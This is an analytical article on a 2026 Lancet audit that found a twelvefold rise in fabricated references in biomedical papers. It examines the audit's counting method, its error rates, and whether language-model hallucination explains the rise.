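# Did language models cause the twelvefold rise in fabricated biomedical citations?

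## Fake references, biomedical archives and the arrival of ChatGPT

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported in the medical journal *The Lancet* that fabricated references, entries in a reference list whose titles match no existing publication, had become more than twelve times as common in biomedical papers since 2023. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, and the team linked it to the spread of AI writing tools such as ChatGPT. Columbia Nursing's announcement, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), describes the rise as "coinciding with" the tools. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the research, says AI has driven the shift, a causal claim that is much harder to establish.

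### What a reference does, and where a false one can go

A medical paper contains many statements that its authors did not establish themselves, such as that a drug halves the number of relapses or that one patient in twenty suffers a certain complication. A reference links each of these statements to the publication that did establish it. In *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, Ansorge (2026) writes that references credit the originator of an idea and let readers verify a claim. Ansorge, writing as a peer reviewer (a researcher who vets manuscripts for journals without pay), describes deadlines of ten days to two weeks and articles that cite fifty or more works. Under those conditions, most citations go unchecked.

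A fabricated reference can affect clinical guidelines through a path that Topaz described to a Chinese reporter, Lin (林, 2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Has AI brought on a crisis in biomedical research?"). Review articles summarise the literature of a field. Systematic reviews, which gather the studies on one question by a fixed method, draw on them, and clinical guidelines, which recommend treatments to doctors, draw on the systematic reviews. Suppose a review article supports a complication rate for some operation with a fabricated reference. Someone writing a systematic review copies the figure and the reference into the introduction without looking the paper up. A guideline panel then cites the systematic review, so the complication rate appears to have a respectable source and the fabricated reference is no longer visible. Topaz says in the Columbia Nursing announcement that some of the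 fake references the team found already appear in systematic reviews.

Researchers have measured this route for a different kind of bad source, retracted clinical trials. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started from 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled their data. They re-ran 3,902 meta-analyses (calculations that combine the results of several studies) without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Sixty-eight reviews with distorted conclusions had contributed to 157 guideline documents.

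Bad material does get through, but these numbers don't carry over to fabricated references. A reviewer can put a retracted trial's data into a calculation, whereas a fabricated reference has no text or data behind it, and anyone who tries to obtain the paper will fail. It can get through only where somebody cites it without reading it, which is likelier in the background passages of a review than in its pooled results. The same caution applies to figures on paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts or places on their author lists, because the papers they produce do exist. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with ties to one suspected mill, which guidelines and policy documents frequently cite.

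### Three ways for a reference to be wrong

In an invented example, a review article includes the sentence "Daily walking lowers blood pressure in people over seventy" and cites two researchers, Harlan and Petrosyan, to support it.

Perhaps Harlan and Petrosyan did run such a trial and find this, but they published it in 2016 and the reference list gives 2019. That is a reference error, in which a real publication is cited with a wrong detail. The reader loses some time searching but can still find the evidence.

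A reference can also have every detail right but cite a real paper that does not support the claim, such as one about walking and sleep in university students. A reader who only checks that the paper exists will miss the error.

A reference is fabricated if it cites a paper that nobody wrote, whether a person or a program made the reference up. For example, a reference list might include "Walking and blood pressure after seventy: a randomised trial", by Harlan and Petrosyan, with a journal, a volume and page numbers, even though no such paper exists.

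The older research literature calls wrong details "citation errors" and unsupported claims "quotation errors", though people outside the field often conflate the two. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts quotation errors into nine categories, including the altered number (a source gives side effects in 30% of participants and the citing paper gives 50%) and the over-generalisation (a finding about Twitter becomes a finding about all social media). It leaves out invented sources because checking whether the work exists can often catch them. Catching an unsupported claim requires comparing the claim with the source.

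The Lancet team checked whether cited papers exist. According to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, the team classed a reference as fabricated when no database search found it, and as a reference error when the paper existed but the identifier in the list belonged to something else. The audit did not check for unsupported claims. The other two faults can be hard to tell apart, because if an author garbles the title, misspells the names and gets the year wrong, a search for a real paper may find nothing. "Unmatched reference" is therefore the safer term for anything a search fails to find.

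### Wrong references before ChatGPT

Wrong details in references were common long before ChatGPT. In a 1985 study of six medical journals, De Lacey and colleagues found errors in 24% of references, "of which 8% were major", meaning that they prevented a reader from identifying the source. A 2008 review by Wager and Middleton found a median error rate of 38% across studies, with a range of 4% to 67%. Both results are given here as reported in an online summary, *Citation accuracy*.

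Unsupported claims are nearly as familiar. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had a problem of this sort. The problem was serious in 11.9% of references, meaning the source did not back the claim at all. They calculated that an average article with fifty references contains about six that are completely wrong. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, describes a paper that cited an article as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, although the article was about treatment and did not discuss causes.

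Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas (2025) repeated their exercise with 46 studies and some 32,000 quotations. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, they found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. These rates are lower than the earlier ones because the method changed. Articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, and the newer analysis divides the errors by the number of citations in the text, while the older one mostly divided by the number of entries in the reference list. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to their original 28 studies, they got 17.0%. They also found no trend over time in material published between 1984 and 2022. Mogull, counting in a similar way, had found 14.5%.

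That flat line gives no sign that authors were growing more careless in the decades before ChatGPT, so the rise after 2023 doesn't look like the continuation of an earlier one. CIDRAP quotes the Lancet letter as saying that about one in four references in medical journals "contains errors", which matches the 25.4% figure from 2015. If the letter's figure comes from there, the errors are mainly claims that a real source fails to support, and the newer method puts the share closer to one in six.

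These studies can't be used to estimate how often references cite papers that don't exist. Jergas and Baethge excluded references so faulty that nobody could trace the source. That was reasonable, since one can't check a claim against a source one doesn't have, but it would also have excluded any fabricated references in the samples.

The evidence that people cited non-existent papers before 2022 is mostly anecdotal. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers that the sources behind superscript reference numbers were "occasionally even imaginary", in a passage Mogull uses as an epigraph. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* (Agaimy, 2025) retells the story of Dr O. Uplavici, who may be the longest-lasting imaginary scientist. In 1887 the Czech pathologist Jaroslav Hlava published a paper called "O úplavici", which means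 "On dysentery". A German abstract left out Hlava's name and gave the title as the author. Bacteriologists credited the experiments to Dr Uplavici of Prague for fifty years, until the English protozoologist Clifford Dobell tracked down the original and published an obituary for Uplavici in 1938. Hlava's paper was real, so this was strictly a reference error, and it lasted because people copied the reference without reading the paper.

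Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a purer case, a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. Neither the paper nor its journal existed. The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one, yet the citation index Web of Science listed 398 citations of it. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, many of whose authors had probably written over a template and forgotten to delete the sample reference at the end. About forty were in established journals, and some of these supported statements about blood pressure or resistance to cancer drugs. The citing authors who answered questions for Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) all blamed some kind of mistake. The citations continued after this publicity, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing,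 2019) reported more than 500.

So editors and reviewers were letting references to a non-existent paper through, hundreds of times, well before any chatbot could write one. But those references all name a single title, and a template explains most of its spread, so they are little evidence of how often authors in those years cited made-up papers that fitted their own arguments, which is what the Lancet team counted. Paper mills are a likelier source of such references. Ansorge writes that they have produced fictitious texts since the 1960s, often with wholly fabricated references, but gives no figure.

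### PubMed, PubMed Central and the identifiers

PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. It held more than 40 million citations and abstracts in March 2025, according to LIMSWiki. A PubMed search covers the title, authors, abstract and similar fields but never the full text, according to Mount Sinai's library guide, *PubMed*. The full text is in PubMed Central (PMC), a separate archive that anyone can read for free. Anyone checking reference lists by the million therefore goes to PMC, and the Lancet team used its Open Access Subset, the articles whose licences allow reuse.

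The overlap between the two collections matters for quality. The core of PubMed is MEDLINE, a set of journals that the library has selected and indexes by subject. But PubMed also includes records from some other life-science journals that deposit their full text in PMC and pass a review by the library. The term "PubMed-indexed" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) therefore covers journals outside MEDLINE as well.

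Every PubMed record has a number, the PMID. Publishers also assign most articles a DOI, a permanent identifier that works as a web link even if the article moves. A fabricated reference can carry a real DOI or PMID that belongs to another paper, so checking it requires comparing the title in the reference list with the title of the linked article. A reader who lands on a real article may not take that step. In March 2023, the journal *JMIR Medical Education* ran an editorial containing an interview with ChatGPT, *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, in which the chatbot cited a paper on mobile apps that the journal had never published. Both of the DOIs it supplied worked, but they led to real articles on other subjects. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a later preprint by the Lancet team,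 reports that the team also found made-up titles paired with the identifiers of unrelated papers in the published literature.

### Language models and three dates

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. It repeatedly predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and adds it. ChatGPT puts such a model behind a chat window, where it continues a user's question with an answer. References follow a very regular format, so a model can write one with fitting names, a real journal and a sensible year without consulting any record of published work. Researchers call a false but plausible statement of this kind a hallucination.

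OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At first it had no access to the web, so it generated references from the model alone. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had search in February 2023, and paying ChatGPT users got a browsing tool later that year. OpenAI launched a proper search function in October 2024 and opened it to all registered users that December. A chatbot with search can look up a paper before citing it, but it may not always do so.

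The Lancet audit covers papers published from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, so it begins a month after ChatGPT's release. Because papers take months to get from submission to publication, those from early 2023 were mostly written without ChatGPT and are the audit's closest thing to a pre-ChatGPT baseline. Fabricated references kept rising through 2025, when anyone with a free ChatGPT account could have had the chatbot search for a paper before citing it. If language models caused the rise, many authors must have kept using them without search, or the search must often have failed to help.

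## How the Lancet audit counted fake references, and what rose twelvefold

Topaz and colleagues measured the rise by using a program to check the reference lists of the papers in PMC's Open Access Subset from 2023 to early 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the program covered 2,471,758 papers and 125,615,773 references, or about 51 references a paper. That was too many to check by hand, so the team filtered the references in stages and ran the full database search only on those that still looked suspicious.

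### From 125.6 million references to 4,046

PMC stores an article as XML, a text format that labels each part of the document, so a program can pick out a reference's title, authors, journal and year without guessing where one ends and the next begins. The PMID has its own label too; one example in the National Library of Medicine's guide to these labels is 6772889. The team kept only the references with a PMID (HealthDay, 2026), which left 97.1 million and removed the other 23%, about 28.5 million, before any check.

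Next, the program fetched the record behind each reference's PMID from PubMed and from Crossref, an agency where publishers register DOIs. It then scored how closely the record resembled the reference, according to CIDRAP. If the entry for Harlan and Petrosyan's invented trial of walking and blood pressure carried the PMID of a paper on knee surgery, the two titles would have almost nothing in common, and the program would flag the reference as suspect.

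Many references that look fabricated are real. Authors shorten titles and leave out subtitles, and one mistyped digit turns a correct PMID into another paper's. The team therefore put the suspect references through a series of filters. One used AI to "distinguish genuine fabrications from formatting discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles", according to the letter, as quoted by Retraction Watch. The AI was a language model, according to the website The Slop.

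The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly works) and Google Scholar. It classed an entry as a reference error if any of the four returned a match, and as a fabricated reference if none did. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz says that this search is the core of the method, "not AI judgment". The four databases cover more than 250 million works, and the program only has to check whether a paper is among them.

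That description is fair for false alarms. If the language model failed to filter out an abbreviated title, the search would usually find the paper and clear it. But if the model misclassified a fabricated title as an abbreviation, the reference was excluded before the search. The language model's mistakes should therefore mostly make the count too low.

The search needs a rule for how closely titles must match, because authors rarely copy a title character for character. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, which reports a later experiment using the same four databases, ignored capitals and punctuation and required a similarity score of at least 0.90. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both titles, so two titles of 100 characters each need 90 characters in common. The team then checked every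 candidate by hand to exclude near-matches to different papers. It concedes that a real paper could still count as fabricated if no database lists it or if a citing author has heavily reworded its title. The Lancet audit has the same weakness. A reference with a real title and invented co-authors would pass the test, because it compares titles.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or one in every 24,000 references checked. Retraction Watch gives 4,406, but that must be a misprint, because Columbia Nursing, the University of Eastern Finland and the other news reports all give 4,046. Of the affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more.

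### Twelve times, six times or ten times

The twelvefold rise was in the fabrication rate, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The rate was about 4 throughout 2023, according to Columbia Nursing. It reached 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with fabricated references also rose, but by less.

| | 2023 | All of 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | 1 January to 18 February 2026 |
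|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4.0 | | 51.3 | 56.9 |
| Compared with 2023 | | | 12.8 times | 14.2 times |
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | | 1 in 277 |
| Compared with 2023 | | 6.2 times | | 10.2 times |
| Fabricated references per affected paper | about 1.1 | | | about 1.6 |

Some of the gap between 12.8 and 6.2 comes from the choice of periods. The 51.3 covers only the last three months of 2025, when the rate was near its highest, while 1 in 458 is an average over the whole year. The reports give no fabrication rate for all of 2025, but we can estimate one. One paper in 458 is 21.8 per 10,000, and if each of those papers had about 1.5 fabricated references, the year's rate was around 33 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. By that estimate, the fabrication rate rose about eightfold between the two full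 years.

The rest of the gap comes from papers with several fabricated references. In one 2025 article on urinary diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, which adds 18 to the audit's count of fabricated references but only one to its count of affected papers. Affected papers averaged about 1.1 fabricated references in 2023 and about 1.6 in early 2026. The 14.2-fold rise in the fabrication rate combines a 10.2-fold rise in affected papers with a 1.4-fold rise in fabricated references per affected paper. Most of the increase comes from papers that would have had none in 2023.

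The early 2026 figures are the least reliable. Columbia Nursing's monthly chart marks its last point with an open symbol because it covers an incomplete period, 1 January to 18 February. Some journals send their articles to PMC sooner than others, so the papers available on 18 February may not be typical of that period. The last quarter of 2025 is a better end point, and the rise up to then is enough to support "more than twelvefold".

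The 2023 baseline of "about 4" fabricated references per 10,000 papers is rounded, and the multiple depends on it. The true figure can't be below 3.5, because 1 paper in 2,828, or 3.5 per 10,000, had at least one fabricated reference. If it lies between 3.5 and 4.5, the rise to late 2025 is between 11 and 15 times. The baseline also comes from few cases. If the audit's papers were spread evenly over time, 2023 had about 790,000 of them, with some 280 affected papers and 315 fabricated references. A count of that size would vary by about 6% through chance alone, far too little to explain the rise.

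Even at the end of the period, in early 2026, only one paper in 277 (0.36%) contained a fabricated reference of the kind the team could detect.

CIDRAP gives a fabrication rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers for review articles, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other types. These figures make sense as counts of papers with at least one fabricated reference. The audit found 11.4 such papers per 10,000 overall, which is the average one would get if about one paper in eight were a review. The figures can't be counts of fabricated references, which is what the rate in the table measures. The audit found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews for the average to be that high.

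The finding therefore probably means that a review is 57% more likely than another paper to contain a fabricated reference. Reviews also tend to have long reference lists, and a longer list is more likely to include a fake. Without a rate per reference, we can't tell whether review authors are any less careful with each one. The difference still matters to readers who rely on reviews, given the path from reviews into guidelines that Topaz describes.

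### How a non-existent paper gets a PMID

A nonexistent paper has no PMID of its own, so each of the 4,046 references must have the PMID of some other paper. How the references got those PMIDs determines which fabricated references the team could find.

A language model may have supplied it, as ChatGPT supplied the two misleading DOIs in the *JMIR Medical Education* interview. In the team's later experiment, one model gave the exact title of a real study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. But the experiment's prompts asked for an identifier, which authors have little reason to request because most journals don't print PMIDs in their reference lists. An author could also add a number by hand, though anyone who looked it up in PubMed would see the other paper's title.

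Publishers' software is a more likely source. Many publishers want every reference to link to PubMed, and Inera's program eXtyles finds the links by sending all the journal references in a manuscript to PubMed's batch citation checker. According to Inera's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction*, if PubMed's title differs a good deal from the author's, the program leaves the reference unchanged and inserts a comment with PubMed's version, which the editor can paste in. An editor who did this to a fabricated reference without thinking would replace it with a reference to a real paper on another subject, and a later check of titles would find nothing wrong.

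Another Inera program, Edifix, looks for PMIDs by approximate matching. It compares a reference's authors, title, journal, volume, issue, pages and date with PubMed's records. It is "more lenient with mismatching article title and author information", in Inera's words, because a journal reference has so many other parts to match. This helps when an honest author has garbled a title. But if the entry for Harlan and Petrosyan includes a real journal, a volume, a year and page numbers, and a different article occupies those pages, most of the parts agree. The program may then attach that article's PMID even though the title and authors are wrong.

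PMC also does its own matching, which Beck and Sequeira (2002) describe in *PubMed Central (PMC)*. When an article arrived in the archive, the software sent PubMed the journal name, year, volume, first page and an author's name for each journal reference, but not the cited article's title. PubMed returned a PMID if it found a match. In their sample, four of five references got a PMID and the fifth got a zero. When PMC loaded an article into its database, it also looked up any PMIDs still missing.

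A later account, the National Center for Biotechnology Information's *The NCBI Handbook* (2013), describes software that searched PMC articles daily for references to other papers and rechecked each article about every two months. PMC stored the identifiers of cited papers in a separate table and did not correct the publishers' text. An invented title would therefore have stayed in the article however many times the software tried to match it.

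These documents describe PMC as it was in 2002 and 2013, so they show only that a fabricated reference could acquire a PMID after its author had finished writing it. In the audit, about 77% of all references had a PMID. Authors rarely type PMIDs in, so software must have attached most of them. It probably also attached most of the PMIDs on the fabricated references, as a reader suspected in a comment under Retraction Watch's article.

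If so, the team could find only fabricated references that resembled a real record closely enough for software to confuse the two. A reference with an invented volume and page would usually get no PMID, so it would be among the 28.5 million that the team set aside. Fabricated references should be more common there than among the references checked, because a paper that doesn't exist should usually fail to match anything in PubMed. Even at the same rate of one in 24,000, the excluded references would contain about 1,200 more. Audits of the same archive that don't depend on PMIDs have produced higher estimates.

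The restriction could also affect the trend. The team's count depends on how many fabricated references authors published and on the chance that each one carried a PMID. If that chance went up, because language models began to copy more real details or because the matching software became more lenient, the count would rise even if authors published no more fakes. But to account for the whole rise, the chance would have to increase about thirteenfold, for instance from 5% to 64%, which is hard to believe over three years. A doubling is more plausible, and would mean that fabricated references rose 6.4-fold rather than 12.8-fold.

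### How many of the 4,046 are real fakes

The audit's precision, the share of flagged references that are truly fabricated, was 91% according to CIDRAP. The team validated the method on 500 records. If those were drawn at random from the flagged references, the margin of error is two or three percentage points either way. At 91% precision, about 3,680 of the 4,046 flagged references would be fabricated, and about 360 would be real publications that the search missed.

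Without such a check, a count of this kind can be badly wrong, as happened with reference lists in AI research. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in AI survey papers about a hundred times too high. For the second version, the researchers extracted 9,012 checkable scholarly references from the source files of 50 papers. Their program verified 8,645 of these and found another 41 to be real works with a faulty identifier, leaving 326 unmatched. When the researchers judged the doubtful cases by hand, they found only 13 fabricated references, so counting all 326 as fabricated would have overstated the number by a factor of 25. Four more references remained unresolved, and another 79 entries were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar documents.

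A false alarm rate of 9% is low by comparison and is unlikely to have produced the rise. False alarms come from real papers with unusual titles or poor database records, and there is no obvious reason these would have become much more common after 2023. If the 360 false alarms were spread evenly over all the papers, they would add about 1.5 to the fabrication rate in every period. Without them, the rate would rise about twentyfold, from 2.5 in 2023 to 49.8 in late 2025, so the false alarms would have made the rise look smaller than it was.

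At the opposite extreme, if all of them fell in the last quarter of 2025, about 660 of that quarter's roughly 1,020 flagged references would remain, and the rise would still be eightfold. These counts assume that the papers were spread evenly over time.

The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the program catches. Practical Neurology lists this among the study's limitations. Checking a random sample of the references that the program had passed would have helped little, because at a rate of one in 24,000, a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain no fabricated references. The team could instead have planted a few hundred invented references in the data and counted how many the program flagged. Low recall would not distort the trend if it stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

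There is also little outside confirmation of the audit's findings. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, and the remaining 45 or so are too few to validate the whole list.

### Objections to the count

Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the findings "serious" but told Retraction Watch that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". In her view, confidence in an AI-assisted audit depends less on the headline number than on how the team designed and validated the system, how it corrected errors and whether others could reproduce the work.

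This objection has some force. The three-page letter in *The Lancet* leaves out details that another group would need to repeat the audit: how different two titles had to be before the program flagged them, what each filter removed and how the team chose the 500 records. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help develop its code, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, which is one more reason to want to see the code. Still, the missing details affect the size of the count more than its trend. If the team ran the same program over every year, a threshold that was too strict or too loose would have been equally so in each of them.

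Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics and research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because the team gave every fabricated reference the same weight. In March 2026, he and David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, had argued in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that some references function as data. The clearest case is the studies pooled in a systematic review, which has no result without them. A fabricated reference among those studies would undermine the review's conclusions, whereas one in the opening paragraph of a laboratory paper might be removed without affecting the findings.

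Hosseini is right that the figure of 4,046 does not measure how much harm the references do. But the harm does not affect the size of the rise, and a fabricated reference in an introduction is as useful for working out the cause as one in a results table. Hosseini also thinks the team picked "low-hanging fruit", and that AI-generated citations which are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, but not wholly invented, are the bigger problem. The team's test of titles would miss nearly all of those.

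The Slop quotes Topaz as calling the numbers "conservative underestimates" and a lower bound. He is almost certainly right that they undercount fabricated references in the biomedical literature, because the team left out every reference without a PMID and every paper outside the Open Access Subset, and the program must have missed some fabricated references among those it checked. Allowing for false alarms, though, the lower bound is nearer 3,700 than 4,046.

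However, one can't assume the same rate for the rest of the literature. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references were concentrated "disproportionately among large open access journals and publishers", and the team's website shows one unnamed publisher with more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. Subscription journals, most of whose papers are outside the subset, may have a lower rate.

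## The case from timing and appearance, and the other causes the authors name

The audit counted fabricated references, but it did not record where any of them came from. To connect the rise with language models, Topaz and colleagues rely on when it happened and on what the references look like. CIDRAP quotes enough of the letter to set out the argument in steps:

1. Language models invent plausible references. Earlier studies, the authors write, put the fabricated share of model-written biomedical references between 30% and 69%.
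2. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023.
3. Biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, so papers written with a model's help would reach PMC from mid-2024 onward.
4. The fabrication rate was flat through 2023 and rose steeply from mid-2024.
5. The fabricated references are on topic, correctly formatted, credited to real researchers and plausibly dated.

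From this the authors conclude that language models are a likely cause, in the summary given by The Decoder.

### How far the authors commit themselves

The letter lists paper mills, intentional misconduct and uncritical use of AI tools as possible sources of fabricated references, and changes in journal indexing as another possible contributor to the rise. According to Practical Neurology, the authors cautioned that their analysis could not determine the cause. In the June interview with 林, Topaz said the study confirmed that the problem exists but did not directly identify its cause. He named paper mills, indexing rules and peer review as factors that compound one another, because an invented reference is published only if nobody checks it.

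He is less guarded near the end of the same interview, where he says the root of the problem is unchecked AI-generated content entering the permanent literature. He told ThePrint that a twelvefold increase is "a systemic shift" and can't be explained by sloppiness. He thinks many of the papers with one or two fabricated references contain honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools and didn't verify the output. The team's later preprint, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, changes the caveat to "an audit of published papers cannot show which models produce them", which assumes that a model produced them.

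Topaz has a personal reason to find this plausible. He told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and, knowing that such tools hallucinate, had checked all the references. The journal's editor still queried one of them. The chatbot had added a paper that did not exist, and Topaz had missed it through several rounds of revision. This experience gave him the idea for the audit. It also shows that a careful expert can miss a reference made up by a chatbot, though one near miss isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

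### Adding up the dates

The second and third premises don't quite imply a rise in mid-2024. With a lag of 100 to 200 days, a paper submitted on the day of ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022, would have come out between 10 March and 18 June 2023, a year or more before the rise steepened. With the same lag, a paper published on 1 July 2024 would have been submitted between mid-December 2023 and late March 2024. The dates fit only if authors began to use language models in ways that produced fabricated citations around the end of 2023.

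| Possible starting point | Papers out after 100 days | Papers out after 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| Search in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 |
| Widespread use by the end of 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| Search in ChatGPT, end of October 2024 | February 2025 | May 2025 |

The real delay is longer than 100 to 200 days, because authors spend months on a manuscript before submitting it, and if a journal rejects it, the wait starts again at another. If this adds half a year, the first papers written with ChatGPT would appear between September and December 2023, which is still too early.

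Preprint servers offer a better test because authors post manuscripts there before peer review, and the papers usually appear within days. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked references from three such servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PMC. They date the steepest rise in fabricated references to mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. That approximate date covers all four collections, so the rise may have come a few months earlier in preprints than in journals. But if the delay was anything like eighteen months on servers with almost no publication lag, slow journals can't explain most of it, and authors must have changed how they worked well after ChatGPT became available.

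### Why the rise might have come late

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation, but the audit's figures make it hard to accept as the full one. On this account, few researchers used a language model in early 2023, more did each month, and fabricated references rose as a result. The rate was flat in 2023, and rounding could hide an increase of at most slightly more than one fabricated reference per 10,000 papers. By the last quarter of 2025 the increase was about 47 per 10,000. If fabricated references rose in proportion to the papers written with a model, and every paper was written with one by late 2025, then only about one paper in fifty could have involved a model in late 2023.

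That looks too low, since Zhao and colleagues cite research that found a rapid uptake of language models for writing in early 2023. But the calculation depends on the flat line in the Lancet audit, which covers only references with a PMID. Zhao and colleagues don't have that restriction and see a first increase in 2023, so the true growth may have been less abrupt.

Authors may instead have changed what they used the models for. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve the English of a finished paper already has a reference list, but someone who asks it for three studies on walking and blood pressure risks getting invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and included a condition that did not ask for citations. None of the 3,030 responses in that condition contained a formal citation, and all the fabricated references came in answer to an explicit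 request. If authors began by polishing their English and started asking for sources a year later, the rate of fabricated citations could have stayed flat while use of the models spread, then climbed quickly.

Topaz's own near miss doesn't fit this account well, because he was only using a chatbot to polish his text. A chatbot rewriting a text full of references, unlike one answering a question, may well add a reference to match the rest. But if polishing often added fabricated references, the rate should have risen in 2023.

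Zhao and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that language models acquired search functions and research tools built on them began to supply citations automatically. Journal papers written with ChatGPT's search function would have appeared only from about February 2025, too late to explain the change in trend in mid-2024. But the Bing chatbot and the browsing tool for paying ChatGPT users came early enough.

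A program that searches for papers should also invent fewer of them. Search could still have increased the total number of fabricated references if it led authors to take far more references from chatbots. If it halved the share that were invented while authors took ten times as many references, the number of fabricated ones would rise fivefold. This might explain why the rate kept climbing in 2025, though it can't explain when the climb began.

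All three explanations are reasonable, but together they make the argument from timing weaker than it first appears. Slow adoption, new habits or new tools could have explained why a steep rise caused by language models began at almost any date from mid-2023 to mid-2025, so the actual start in mid-2024 adds only a little support for language models as the cause. A steep rise before ChatGPT would have been strong evidence against this explanation, but the audit begins in January 2023 and could not have found one.

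### Ten weeks without ChatGPT

Given the authors' range for publication lag, only the papers in the audit published before 10 March 2023 were certainly submitted before ChatGPT's release. Those published from then until 18 June are a mixture of papers submitted before and after the release, and all later ones were submitted after it. The period before 10 March covers just under ten weeks of the audit. If the audit's papers were spread evenly over time, that period contains about 147,000 papers and, at 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, about 60 fabricated references.

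Sixty cases are enough for a rough estimate of the starting level, but too few to tell whether the rate had been steady for a decade or climbing since 2019. An earlier climb would need some cause other than ChatGPT. The rate stayed flat through the rest of 2023, which is some evidence against such a climb, since a strong earlier trend should have continued into that year. Zhao and colleagues, whose data begin in 2020, found a fairly stable rate of unmatched references until late 2022.

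### Whether a convincing fake points to a machine

The fifth premise concerns appearance. In the 2025 paper on urinary diversion surgery, the 18 fabricated references all fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024, according to the passage CIDRAP quotes. A language model writes references like these, but so would a competent fraudster, who knows that an off-topic title by an unknown author invites a check. We therefore can't tell from these features which of them produced the references.

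In the interview with 林, Topaz contrasts the AI fakes with older faults, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding, where the cited article at least existed. This distinguishes invented references from careless errors, but it doesn't show whether a person or a machine invented them. The relevant comparison is with references that people made up before 2022, and there is very little evidence about those.

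The team's collection method also favours realistic fakes. Editors and reviewers are more likely to stop clumsy ones before publication. The audit could then find only published fakes with a PMID, and a reference probably had to resemble a real record to get one. References that survived both steps would look convincing whether a person or a language model invented them.

A better argument is that the fakes are pointless. An author who knows the leading urologists in a narrow field can find a real paper by one of them in PubMed within a minute, and a real paper is safer to cite. A fraudster has a reason to invent a reference only when no real one supports the claim, but a language model will produce a false title even where a real paper would have served just as well. Thousands of unnecessary fabrications are therefore more likely if language models wrote them. To test this, someone would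 have to check how often a real paper could have supported the sentence that cites a fabricated one.

Fabricated references also differ statistically from genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues examined the authors named in arXiv reference lists and found that those in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher's profile. Many, but not all, of the fakes are credited to real researchers. The names that did match a profile belonged to people with 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. The hallucinated references also named smaller teams, and their last author was less often the senior one, although many scientific fields customarily list the senior author last.

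*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* likewise found that fabricated references list fewer authors, 1.81 on average. It also describes a classifier trained to tell fabricated references from genuine ones by their text alone. Given one of each, the classifier ranks the fabricated one as more suspect about 83% of the time, even when the fabricated reference came from a language model not seen in training.

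Such traces could in principle identify machine-written references, but these comparisons are with genuine references. A person who makes up a reference might also name two famous authors and leave out the ten junior colleagues. To test whether only machines leave these traces, researchers would need fakes that people are known to have written, perhaps from paper-mill manuscripts of the 2010s.

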